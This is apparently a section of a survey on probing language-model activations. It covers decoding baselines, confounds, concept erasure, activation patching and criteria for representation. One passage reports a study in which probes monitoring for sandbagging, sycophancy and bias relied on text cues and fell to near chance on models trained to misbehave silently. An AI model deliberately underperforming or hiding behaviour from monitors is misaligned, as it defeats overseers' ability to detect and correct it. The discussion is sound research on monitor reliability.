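One way to separate the two is to give the probe the obvious cues and measure how much the activations add. *Conditional probing* (2021) trains one probe on a baseline $B$, with zeros in place of the activation, and another on the baseline and the activation $x$ together. For a numerical fact, the comparison comes down to a difference between two decoding R² values:

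$$\text{gain} = R^2_{B,x} - R^2_B$$

Comparing a probe on the baseline with a probe on the activations alone can hide what the activations add. Suppose spelling explains 0.4 of the variance in birth years, and the model's activations at some layer have lost the spelling but contain other information that explains a further 0.3. The layer alone scores lower than the spelling alone, so it appears to add nothing. A probe on both scores 0.7, which is 0.3 more than spelling alone.

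It is hard to judge whether a gain of 0.3 is large without knowing the highest score any predictor could reach. If spelling alone scores 0.4, a layer that adds 0.3 explains half of the remaining variance when a perfect score of 1 is possible, but all of the variance that can still be explained when names are too ambiguous for any predictor to exceed 0.7.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

In *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026), Pranjal Garg, a different Garg from the one behind the superposition bounds, adds this missing upper reference point. The input floor is the best decoding R² available from a stated set of simple inputs, such as the spelling of a name. The ceiling is the best available from the full input, given unlimited knowledge. The headroom is the gap between them, and the fraction of it that a probe recovers is

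$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{dec}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

A probe can score below the floor because the activations it reads may have lost some of the simple inputs. A score at or below the floor is not evidence that the activations encode anything beyond those inputs.

When a target depends on both the simple inputs and something else that the model has to infer or recall, headroom can vanish in two ways. The target may barely depend on this other factor (weak target sensitivity), so the simple inputs alone bring the floor up to the ceiling. A list of American counties with the state in every name comes close to this case, because the model has to recall only the position within the state. Or the full input may contain little information about the other factor (weak identification), so the ceiling drops to the floor's level. If a list identified people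 only by common surnames, even a model that knew every Smith's employer could not tell which Smith was meant.

*How High Is 0.6?* tests the formula on small transformers that combine the results of several scientific studies. The input contains each study's result and its sampling error. To weight the studies correctly, the model must also infer how much the true effects differ between them. The probe's target was the logarithm of the studies' total weight, for which the floor and ceiling can be computed exactly:

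| | Original data | Noisier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Decoding R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom recovered | 78% | 82% |

The score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, and the conditional gain from 0.58 to 0.31, because the noisier data contained less information about the target. The model's activations still captured about the same fraction of that information, so the drops don't indicate a worse representation. Scores for learned facts could fall for the same reason if a researcher switched from full names to surnames.

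### Spelling floors for places and dates

*How High Is 0.6?* then computes spelling floors for the six datasets on which Gurnee and Tegmark probed Llama-2. It counts every sequence of two to four characters in each name, trains several kinds of predictor on these counts, picks the one that does best on validation data and scores it on the original test set. The predictors are given the same strings as the model, including rewritten ones such as "Iowa's Dallas County".

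There is no good way to estimate the ceiling here, because a predictor would need to know where every place is. The paper sets it to 1:

| Dataset | Spelling floor (95% interval) | Headroom recovered, 7B | Headroom recovered, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 70% | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 (0.44–0.48) | 63% | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 (0.29–0.37) | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 (0.59–0.62) | 46% | 58% |
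| Songs, films and books | 0.16 (0.05–0.28) | 75% | 86% |
| Headlines | 0.45 (0.43–0.47) | 21% | 54% |

The claims about the world and the United States still hold under this test. Spelling alone can account for more than half of the raw R² for each, but the probes also explain most of the variance that spelling does not. The split by creator may explain the low floor for songs, films and books, since cues from one singer's titles help little with another's.

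The claim about New York City does not survive. The 70B model's probe scored 0.359, which is inside the floor's interval. At the two ends of that interval, the headroom recovered is

$$\frac{0.359 - 0.29}{1 - 0.29} \approx 10\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.359 - 0.37}{1 - 0.37} \approx -2\%$$

This range would be wider if it included the uncertainty in the probe's own score. The same calculation gives 77 to 78% for world places. The 70B model may lead the smaller ones in New York only because it is better at using the borough names and numbers in the strings. Gurnee and Tegmark's test with held-out boroughs also suggests this, since the probes did only slightly better than chance.

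These percentages are approximate. If some names are ambiguous, a ceiling of 1 is too high, which makes the recovered fraction too low. A better predictor from spelling would raise the floor and lower the fraction. The predictors that set the floors could be nonlinear, while the probes were linear, which puts the probes at a slight disadvantage.

The 7B model's activations may contain some knowledge of the city despite the −17%, because they may also have lost part of the spelling, as in the example of the birth years. Giving a probe both the character counts and the activations would show whether the activations add anything to the spelling. *How High Is 0.6?* runs this combined test on the scientific studies and on a board game, but not on New York.

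### Truth, users and the Othello board

The baseline for a truth probe is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the wording of a statement. This accuracy was near 50% on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, but 97 to 99% on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. The wording of the two numbers is enough to predict whether such a statement is true, so we learn little about the model from a probe trained and tested on these statements.

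Transfer between datasets is better evidence, because wording patterns learned from one dataset seldom help on another. A wording classifier trained on the number comparisons labeled 49% of Spanish–English translations correctly, while Marks and Tegmark's probes labeled 97% correctly. When trained on statements about cities and their negations and tested on negated translations, the classifier scored 50% and the probes scored 96 to 99%.

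In other pairs of datasets, the cues reverse. A classifier trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, since the same wording has the opposite truth value. The 13B model's probe scored 7% on this transfer, so it may have relied on much the same cues, while the 70B model's probe scored 55%. The headroom formula isn't meaningful when the floor is far below chance, so *How High Is 0.6?* compares the raw accuracies instead.

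The formula also becomes unstable when the floor is very high. Earlier work trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 94 to 98%. A classifier that saw only the words of the conversations reached 92 to 98%. With so little room above the floor, a difference of one or two points becomes a recovered fraction of 27% for gender and −24% for education. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had written these conversations while playing users with the given attributes, so the text contained clues to those attributes by design. The probe accuracies are therefore no evidence that Llama-2-Chat has a model of its users, though it may still have one.

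The Othello board shows how much depends on the choice of simple inputs. In Othello, a move can flip the opponent's discs to the player's own colour. Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained on lists of moves, and earlier studies had found that probes could read the state of each square from its activations. Because the moves determine the board, the ceiling is exactly 1. The table gives three floors, each of which includes the inputs of the one above it, and the headroom that linear probes recovered for two ways of labelling the squares:

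| Simple inputs | Floor accuracy | "Black, white or empty" | "Mine, theirs or empty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 62% | 33% | 96% |
| Recent moves near the square | 66% | 24% | 96% |
| Who placed each disc, ignoring flips | 80–81% | −30% | 92% |

With "black or white" labels, the probe seems to beat the floor, but it no longer does once the floor includes who placed each disc. With labels relative to the player whose turn it is, the probe recovers almost everything that the flips add. This difference makes sense if the model stores "mine or theirs". A disc's colour then depends on how that combines with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't compute because it only takes a weighted sum.

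### Static vectors for words and entities

Barenholtz argues for static word vectors as a more demanding baseline than spelling. These vectors, such as fastText's, are fixed for each word and based on which other words it tends to appear with. Barenholtz represented each of Gurnee and Tegmark's world places and historical figures by the average of the vectors for the words in its name, so no network processed the name as a whole. Ridge regression on these averages reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

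Word associations can contain this much geographic information without explicit coordinates. In one set of word vectors, the names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of western places were closer to American universities such as "ucla" and "purdue".

These scores are no higher than the spelling baselines of 0.61 and 0.60 for the same datasets. The two kinds of baseline are not directly comparable, because the spelling predictors had more features, could be nonlinear and covered every name. Even so, averaged word vectors do not seem much harder to beat than character counts.

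A stronger version of the baseline uses vectors for Wikipedia articles. Each article has its own vector, so Paris in Texas no longer shares one with Paris in France. Barenholtz compared these with other representations on the places and people that have such a vector:

| Representation | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error | R² for year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors, trained on the same text | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
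| Article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Llama-2 7B on year of death to within statistical uncertainty. On coordinates, they match Pythia's R² but have twice the median error, so the two are less alike than R² suggests.

Barenholtz concludes that decoding accuracy alone cannot distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words. This is a fair criticism of claims about world models, but it does not show that the language models failed to learn the facts. An article vector's information about Cleopatra comes from training text about her. If a regression can predict her century from the vector, the vector contains a learned fact, or at least something closely correlated with one. A match between article vectors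 and Llama-2 therefore suggests only that dating a known person does not require a deep network.

The article vectors also have a large advantage, as Barenholtz acknowledges. Each vector already represents a specific entity, whereas Llama-2 must identify the person or place from a few tokens in the prompt. The vectors were trained on Wikipedia, which is the source of the datasets.

The right baseline depends on the question. To test whether a model has learned where places are, we should compare the probe with a spelling predictor, which uses only the spelling of the names and the training labels. Static vectors are the better baseline for testing whether processing a name in context adds to what is already associated with it. For Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people, whose names reveal nothing about their employers, the baseline is the 1.5% from guessing.

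### Confounds that coincide with the label

Researchers also often respond to a suspected shortcut by removing it from the activations and probing what remains. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction means finding the best explanation for some observations). They ran Qwen3-14B on 250 problems from a benchmark for each type. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

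Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to predict each activation from the problem's benchmark, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response, and subtracted the prediction. On the remainder, the probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They concluded that the probe had detected only the format of the tasks.

The experiment cannot support this conclusion. The deductive, inductive and abductive problems each came from a different benchmark, so the benchmark label and the reasoning label divide the data identically. Subtracting everything that the benchmark predicts makes the three groups' average activations nearly identical, and a linear probe would then fail even if the model represented the type of reasoning perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the method may remove genuine signal, and they leave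 the test without the benchmark label to future work. When they restricted the data to the two benchmarks with four options, accuracy stayed near 100%, so the number of options does not explain the original score either.

They are right, though, that the original 100% is also uninformative. Each label has only one benchmark, so nothing can separate the type of reasoning from the benchmark's vocabulary and style. A better dataset would contain several types of reasoning in the same format.

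Barenholtz ran a similar test on places grouped by country, but here the label, a place's coordinates, also varies within each group. Removing everything that a place's country predicts from Llama-2's activations lowered R² for coordinates to 0.01 or less. This was almost inevitable, because differences between countries make up 96 to 97% of the variance in coordinates. But a new probe on the remaining activations ordered places within a country better than the original probe had. The within-country correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude.

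The original probe had presumably used most of its capacity to separate countries. After Barenholtz also removed whatever the averaged word vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore contains some geographic information that neither country membership nor those vectors explain, although the article vectors might explain some of it.

### Evidence left in the text

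A probe can also succeed because the text states what the probe is meant to detect. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 study, examined probes that monitor language models for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. In many test sets, the system prompt asks for the behaviour or the model's written reasoning mentions it. Filtering out such text lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

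The study also included models trained to behave in these ways without ever saying so. On these models, the AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 for sandbagging, which is almost chance, compared with 0.89. Part of the drop could come from the training itself, which may have changed how the models represent the behaviour. But testing these models avoids a possible weakness of filtering, which is that activations at later tokens can still carry information from the removed text.

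Probes for learned facts are open to the same kind of leak. If a biography mentions that someone commutes to Meta's headquarters, an employer probe on a later sentence may be picking up the employer from the biography rather than from what the model learned in training. Removing the employer's name would not prevent this, because the headquarters, products and colleagues also point to the company.

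## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

Suppose a probe predicts people's employers from the activations at their names far better than any predictor given only the spelling, and nothing in the prompt reveals the answer. The employer is then readable, meaning that a weighted sum of the activation predicts it for new people. The claim that the model represents the employer is stronger. It means that part of the activation stands in for the employer and is available to later layers. The further claim that the model uses the employer means that its answers would change if that part of the activation changed.

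A score above the input floor shows only that the fact is readable. A latitude probe could reach such a score on a model that stores only which country each town is in. Even a model that represents latitude might use it to answer questions about climate but not questions about mayors.

### Properties that a task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) gave an early demonstration of the difference between what a probe reads and what a model uses. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the task, they used only sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the answer. They also trained the same networks on an equally large sample with mixed tenses.

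Probes then had to tell past from present in new sentences, where guessing scores 50%. For one type of network, probe accuracy was 82.8% when the network had been trained only on the past tense and 82.9% when it had been trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the networks' starting word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. With random starting vectors, accuracy on the full dataset fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

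The experiment shows that useless information can persist, though training also does not push a network to discard a property that never varies. A language model is a harder case because almost any property helps to predict some text, so we have to ask whether the model uses a property for a particular output.

### Removing a property by projection

One way to find out is to remove the property and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with a method called iterative nullspace projection. For a yes-or-no property, it works as follows:

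1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations, and scale its weight vector to length 1. Call the result $w$.
2. Subtract each activation's component along $w$:

$$x' = x - (w\cdot x)\,w$$

3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations. It may still succeed, because other directions can carry the same property. If so, remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.
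5. Feed the edited activations to the rest of the model and compare its output with the original.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to the final activations of BERT, which predicts words from the text on both sides. Before any removal, BERT predicted the right word 94% of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | With random directions removed |
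|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes identified phrase boundaries well, yet removing the phrase-boundary information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with how much removal hurt predictions, although six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

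The result for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks. The procedure left only 30 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing random directions accounts for 82 of the 87 points lost. The result for phrase boundaries depends on whether BERT's input includes the word it is predicting, as it did in this experiment. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were larger than those from removing random directions.

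A newer method needs only one step. *LEACE* (2023) derives the smallest edit that leaves the activations uncorrelated with a property. If the property's value $z$ is known for every item, the edit is

$$x' = x - a\,(z - \bar z),$$

where $a$ is the slope from the reverse regression that gives the activation share. The edit therefore removes exactly the variance that the activation share counts. Erasing a fact with an activation share of 0.1% removes only 0.1% of the variance, yet it lowers the best possible linear decoding R² to zero.

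Without access to $z$, the method uses a different formula. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for a yes-or-no property, this formula removes at most one direction after rescaling the activations to make them uncorrelated. It also warns that a linear score can still have an AUROC above chance afterwards, because equal group averages do not guarantee equal rankings.

### Damage to other features

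Removing a property can also make it seem important to a model that doesn't use it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, trace this to the probe, which may give weight to other features even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. They prove this for classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. If another feature happens to separate those nearest examples, using it widens the margin.

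Suppose an invented model has two coordinates. The first, $x_1$, is 2 for French people and −2 for everyone else. The second, $x_2$, is 1 for musicians and −1 for everyone else. The model's output says "musician" whenever $x_2$ is positive and ignores nationality. In the probe's training data, most of the French people are musicians, and the nationality probe ends up with the weights (0.8, 0.6). It classifies everyone correctly, but removing its direction changes the second coordinate to

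$$x_2' = 0.64\,x_2 - 0.48\,x_1$$

This value is −0.32 for French musicians, −1.6 for other French people, and positive for everyone who is not French. The output used to depend only on occupation and now depends only on nationality. Anyone who saw half the musicians misclassified would wrongly conclude that the model had relied on nationality.

Elazar and colleagues checked for collateral damage by giving the true labels back to the model and retraining its last layers. That check would not detect the problem here, because a retrained layer that receives nationality can use it to compute $x_2$ from $x_2'$.

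Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in practice. They trained a classifier to detect contradictions between sentences without relying on negation words such as "never", and then removed information about negation from its activations. Whenever negation correlated with contradiction in the data used for the removal, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used negation.

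Changing a property's value may be safer than removing it. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of edit on BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs. They trained separate probes to measure how completely an edit changed the subject's grammatical number and how little it affected another noun's. Edits that switched the value were more reliable than removal at every layer, though no method was reliable at every layer. Canby and colleagues conclude that the most serious objections to causal probing mostly concern removal. Their evidence comes from one model and two yes-or-no properties, and depends on other probes to judge the edits.

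### Patching along a direction

Activation patching changes a value by copying it from another run. Let $x_B$ be the activation for one person, $x_A$ the activation for another, and $v$ a direction of length 1. The patched activation is

$$x_B' = x_B + (v\cdot x_A - v\cdot x_B)\,v$$

The patched activation has person A's value along $v$ and person B's values along all perpendicular directions. If the model uses the year of birth encoded along $v$, it should now give A's year for B.

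A related method adds multiples of a direction to the activations, without a second person. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, used it on Llama 2 13B. They found their directions with partial least squares, a regression method that looks for directions along which the activations vary together with the target, here the model's own answers. Seven directions were enough to reach an R² of 0.91 for year of birth.

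They then asked the model when the philosopher Karl Popper was born. The unedited model correctly answered 1902. As they moved the activation one way along the leading direction, the answer became 1929, 1932 and 1941. Moving it the other way gave 1887 and 1882, and larger shifts gave 1619 and then 1815. A similar edit raised the model's answer for the population of Zittau, a German town, from 40,000 to 7.5 billion. Moving activations along directions found by regression can therefore change factual answers, mostly in the expected order, but not by predictable amounts.

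How the researcher fits the probe matters a great deal. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted birth-year probes to the activations of 8,000 people in Llama-2 7B and patched along each probe's direction. The prompt ended in "was born in 19", and they compared the decade the model predicted with that of the other person. They also trained a direction specifically to make the patch succeed:

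| Direction | R² on the training names | Typical error after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.93 | 37 years |
| Ridge probe, penalty of 10,000 | 0.75 | 27 years |
| Direction trained to change the answer | 0.31 | 25 years |

The error is also 37 years without any patch, so patching with the highest-scoring probe had no effect. Part of that probe's score comes from overfitting, since a probe fitted to random labels would reach an R² of about 0.51 with 4,096 dimensions and 8,000 people. Emneby and colleagues repeated the test on a small transformer for which they could list every possible short input, which left no sampling error. The unpenalised probe still failed to steer the output, so overfitting is not the whole explanation.

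They explain the failure by the weight that a probe gives to each principal component of the activations:

$$w_j = \frac{\text{covariance of component } j \text{ with the fact}}{\text{variance of component } j + \lambda/n}$$

Without a penalty, a component with almost no variance can get a very large weight because of a tiny covariance, even if the model doesn't use that component. A large $\lambda$ prevents this. As $\lambda$ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances, so the probe turns towards $a$, the direction found by the reverse regression. Steering improved as $\lambda$ increased, up to a point, and then got worse.

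Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty that steered best on the same people, so the 27-year error may be slightly too low. An error that large within a single century also leaves much of the model's answer unexplained. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a penalty by decoding score and then treat the probe's direction as the one the model uses.

### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

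*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a toy network to show that a successful patch can be misleading too. The network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals $x$. The third value carries the input to the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it were not always zero.

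If we now run the network on 1 and patch in the component from the run on 5 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output we would expect from replacing the input with 5, although neither of the values the patch changed normally carries the input to the output. The runs differ along this direction because of the first value, but the patch changes the output by making the second nonzero.

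MLP sublayers allow many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden units that write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the hidden units have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues trained directions in the MLPs of GPT-2 XL so that patching along them would change factual answers, for example to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The patches often worked, but they stopped working when restricted to the part of the direction that affects the MLP's output. Patching the whole hidden layer also had almost no effect.

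Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less vulnerable because everything earlier layers write at a position has to pass through it. In a task where GPT-2 small chose between two names, a patch along one residual-stream direction flipped 75% of the answers. The patch still flipped 63% after they removed the part of the direction that the most relevant attention heads could not read. Residual-stream probes therefore have some protection, but only at the patched token, since information can also reach the answer through other tokens.

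Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as ordinary facts about how networks distribute information. They point out that the MLP patch in the two-names task flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues used a more sensitive measure based on the model's confidence, by which the patch had nearly half the effect needed to flip the typical answer.

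In their reply, Wu and colleagues also apply the test for illusions to the toy network's third value, which does carry the input. When they remove the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output, they get an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject this direction. They get 1.8 only because they don't rescale the shortened direction. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives 5, but the misleading direction then gives 5 as well. Either way, the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network, and Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial there.

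Their more serious objection is to the factual experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. The direction only had to learn to swap one answer for another, so it might not work for any other pair. A better test would be to train one direction on many facts, try it on new ones, and compare the result with patching the whole activation.

### Decoded quantities that the output does not read

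In *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026), the correct procedure for the task is known, so the researchers could test each of its steps. They trained small transformers to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$, where $D$ is the position of the digit, counting from zero on the right. The answer is

$$y = \lfloor N/B^D \rfloor \bmod B$$

For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, we divide 255 by 16 and round down to get 15, then take the remainder when 15 is divided by 16, which is also 15. The networks answered 99.8% of new questions correctly.

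Linear probes could read every step of this calculation from the residual stream. The scores are cross-validated R² values, and the last column gives the score of a linear regression on $N$, $B$ and $D$ themselves:

| Quantity | Where probes read it best | R² from activations | R² from the raw inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B^D$ | Token for $D$, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| $N/B^D$ | Token for $D$, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
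| $N/B^D$, rounded down | Token for $D$, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| The answer | Output, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Probes could already read much of this from untrained networks, in some cases nearly as well as after training, even though it looks like a network carrying out the formula in order. For $N/B^D$ at the token for $D$, training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect score.

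Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions take from the token for $D$. They ran the network on one question but replaced what the output's attention read from that token with what it would have read in another question. If the output positions were reading the quotient $N/B^D$ there, the answer should change when the two questions differ in any one of $N$, $B$ or $D$. The answer never changed when they differed only in $N$ or only in $B$, but when they differed only in $D$, the network gave the other question's answer 99.8% of the time.

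The output therefore uses this token to determine which digit to find, but does not take the quotient from it, even though a probe can read the quotient there with an R² of 0.96. A search for the attention connections that matter also found mostly separate routes for $N$, $B$ and $D$, which meet only at the output. Darade and Thorat do not claim that the network never computes the quotient, because they did not work out what happens at the output positions.

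These quantities follow from the prompt and are not learned facts, but the same test would work for birth years. A researcher could take the information the model moves from a person's name to the end of a question and replace it with what the model would move from the name of someone with the same nationality and occupation but a different birth year.

### When a probe predicts the effect of an edit

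An analysis from October 2026 works out when a regression on ordinary prompts correctly predicts what an edit will do. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, fitted probes that predict how probable the model finds the right answer from the strength of a single feature. The probe's slope implies how much the output should change when a researcher edits that feature. They compared this with the effect calculated from the model's derivatives,

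$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x)\cdot\nabla F(x)\big],$$

where $F$ is the model's output, $\nabla F$ is its gradient and $\Delta(x)$ is the change that the edit makes to the activation.

The difference between the two predictions splits exactly into three parts. The first arises when the output is a nonlinear function of the activations, so that a straight line fitted across prompts has a different slope from the model's local response. The second arises when the edit moves only some of the coordinates that normally vary together. For example, if two coordinates are always equal and the output equals the second, a probe on the first has a slope of 1, but editing the first doesn't change the output. The third is zero when the edit is the same for every prompt, and matters when larger edits tend to fall on prompts where the model is more sensitive, or less sensitive, than usual.

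These errors were large in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Among features that an importance test had linked to a task, the effect calculated from derivatives was typically 3 to 5% of the probe's slope. When the researchers switched off single features, derivatives correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases, while the probe did so in 17 to 35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because it often predicted no change, which counted as wrong. It did this because it read only the last token, and many features were active only at earlier ones.

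The exact percentages do not apply to content probes, which predict a fact rather than the model's output. But the calculation from derivatives takes only one backward pass per prompt, so a researcher could use it to check a birth-year direction before running any patches. The calculation is reliable only for fairly small edits.

### Philosophical criteria for representation

Philosophers have tried to say what a state must do, beyond carrying information, to count as a representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that are jointly sufficient, and leaves open whether all of them are necessary. Here they are applied to year of birth in the Llama 2 models:

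| Condition | What it requires | Evidence for year of birth |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The state reduces uncertainty about the fact | A probe that works on new names shows this |
| Exploitability | The system can adjust its behaviour to that information in a way that fits its content | Edits along some directions make the answers earlier or later |
| Behaviour | Using the information enables behaviour that holds up when conditions change slightly | Largely untested |
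| Role | The state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour | Partial: patching reduced the typical error from 37 to 27 years |

Even an untrained network can meet the information condition. Yetman gives the example of a street map, which also carries information about the ink available where it was printed. Someone who uses the map only to find their way doesn't use the information about ink, so for them the map represents streets and not ink. Similarly, a probe alone can show that a model carries information about the year of birth, but not whether the model uses it.

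An edit shows exploitability only if the model's answer changes in a way that matches the edit. If an edit towards later years only makes the model produce nonsense, this shows that the activation affects the output, but not that it represents a year.

Both experiments on year of birth used direct questions about the year, so they provide little evidence about the behaviour condition. A model that represents the year should also be able to use it to answer which of two people is older, or how old someone was in 1945, and one edit to the representation should change all of these answers consistently. The role condition requires the state to affect the model's output in normal operation, so a patch that works only through a dormant pathway would not satisfy it.

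Under Yetman's conditions, researchers who claim that a model represents a fact must also show that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it, so they would accept weaker evidence. Anyone who reports a probe score should therefore state which meaning of "represents" they intend.

### The case for probes

Probes take far less compute than causal tests, which need new runs of the model for every edit. Heinzerling and Inui tried 80 edit strengths on each of 100 test entities, which takes 8,000 edited runs for a single direction. Probes can narrow down which layers, tokens and facts are worth testing this way. Darade and Thorat used probes to single out the token for $D$ and form a precise hypothesis to test there.

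Each neuron reads the activation through a weighted sum, as a linear probe does, so the best linear probe limits what a single neuron can read in one step. If a well-powered study finds that no linear probe can read employers at some token and layer, no single neuron there can read them directly either, although several neurons together might.

Some probe directions influence the model's answers, as the experiments on birth years showed. Interventions along Marks and Tegmark's truth directions also changed whether a model labelled statements true, and steering along a curve fitted to release dates changed the years a model gave.

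For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information. For example, Gottesman and Geva's predictions of how accurately a model will answer are just as useful if the model never uses the direction the probe reads, as long as the predictions stay accurate on the questions people actually ask.
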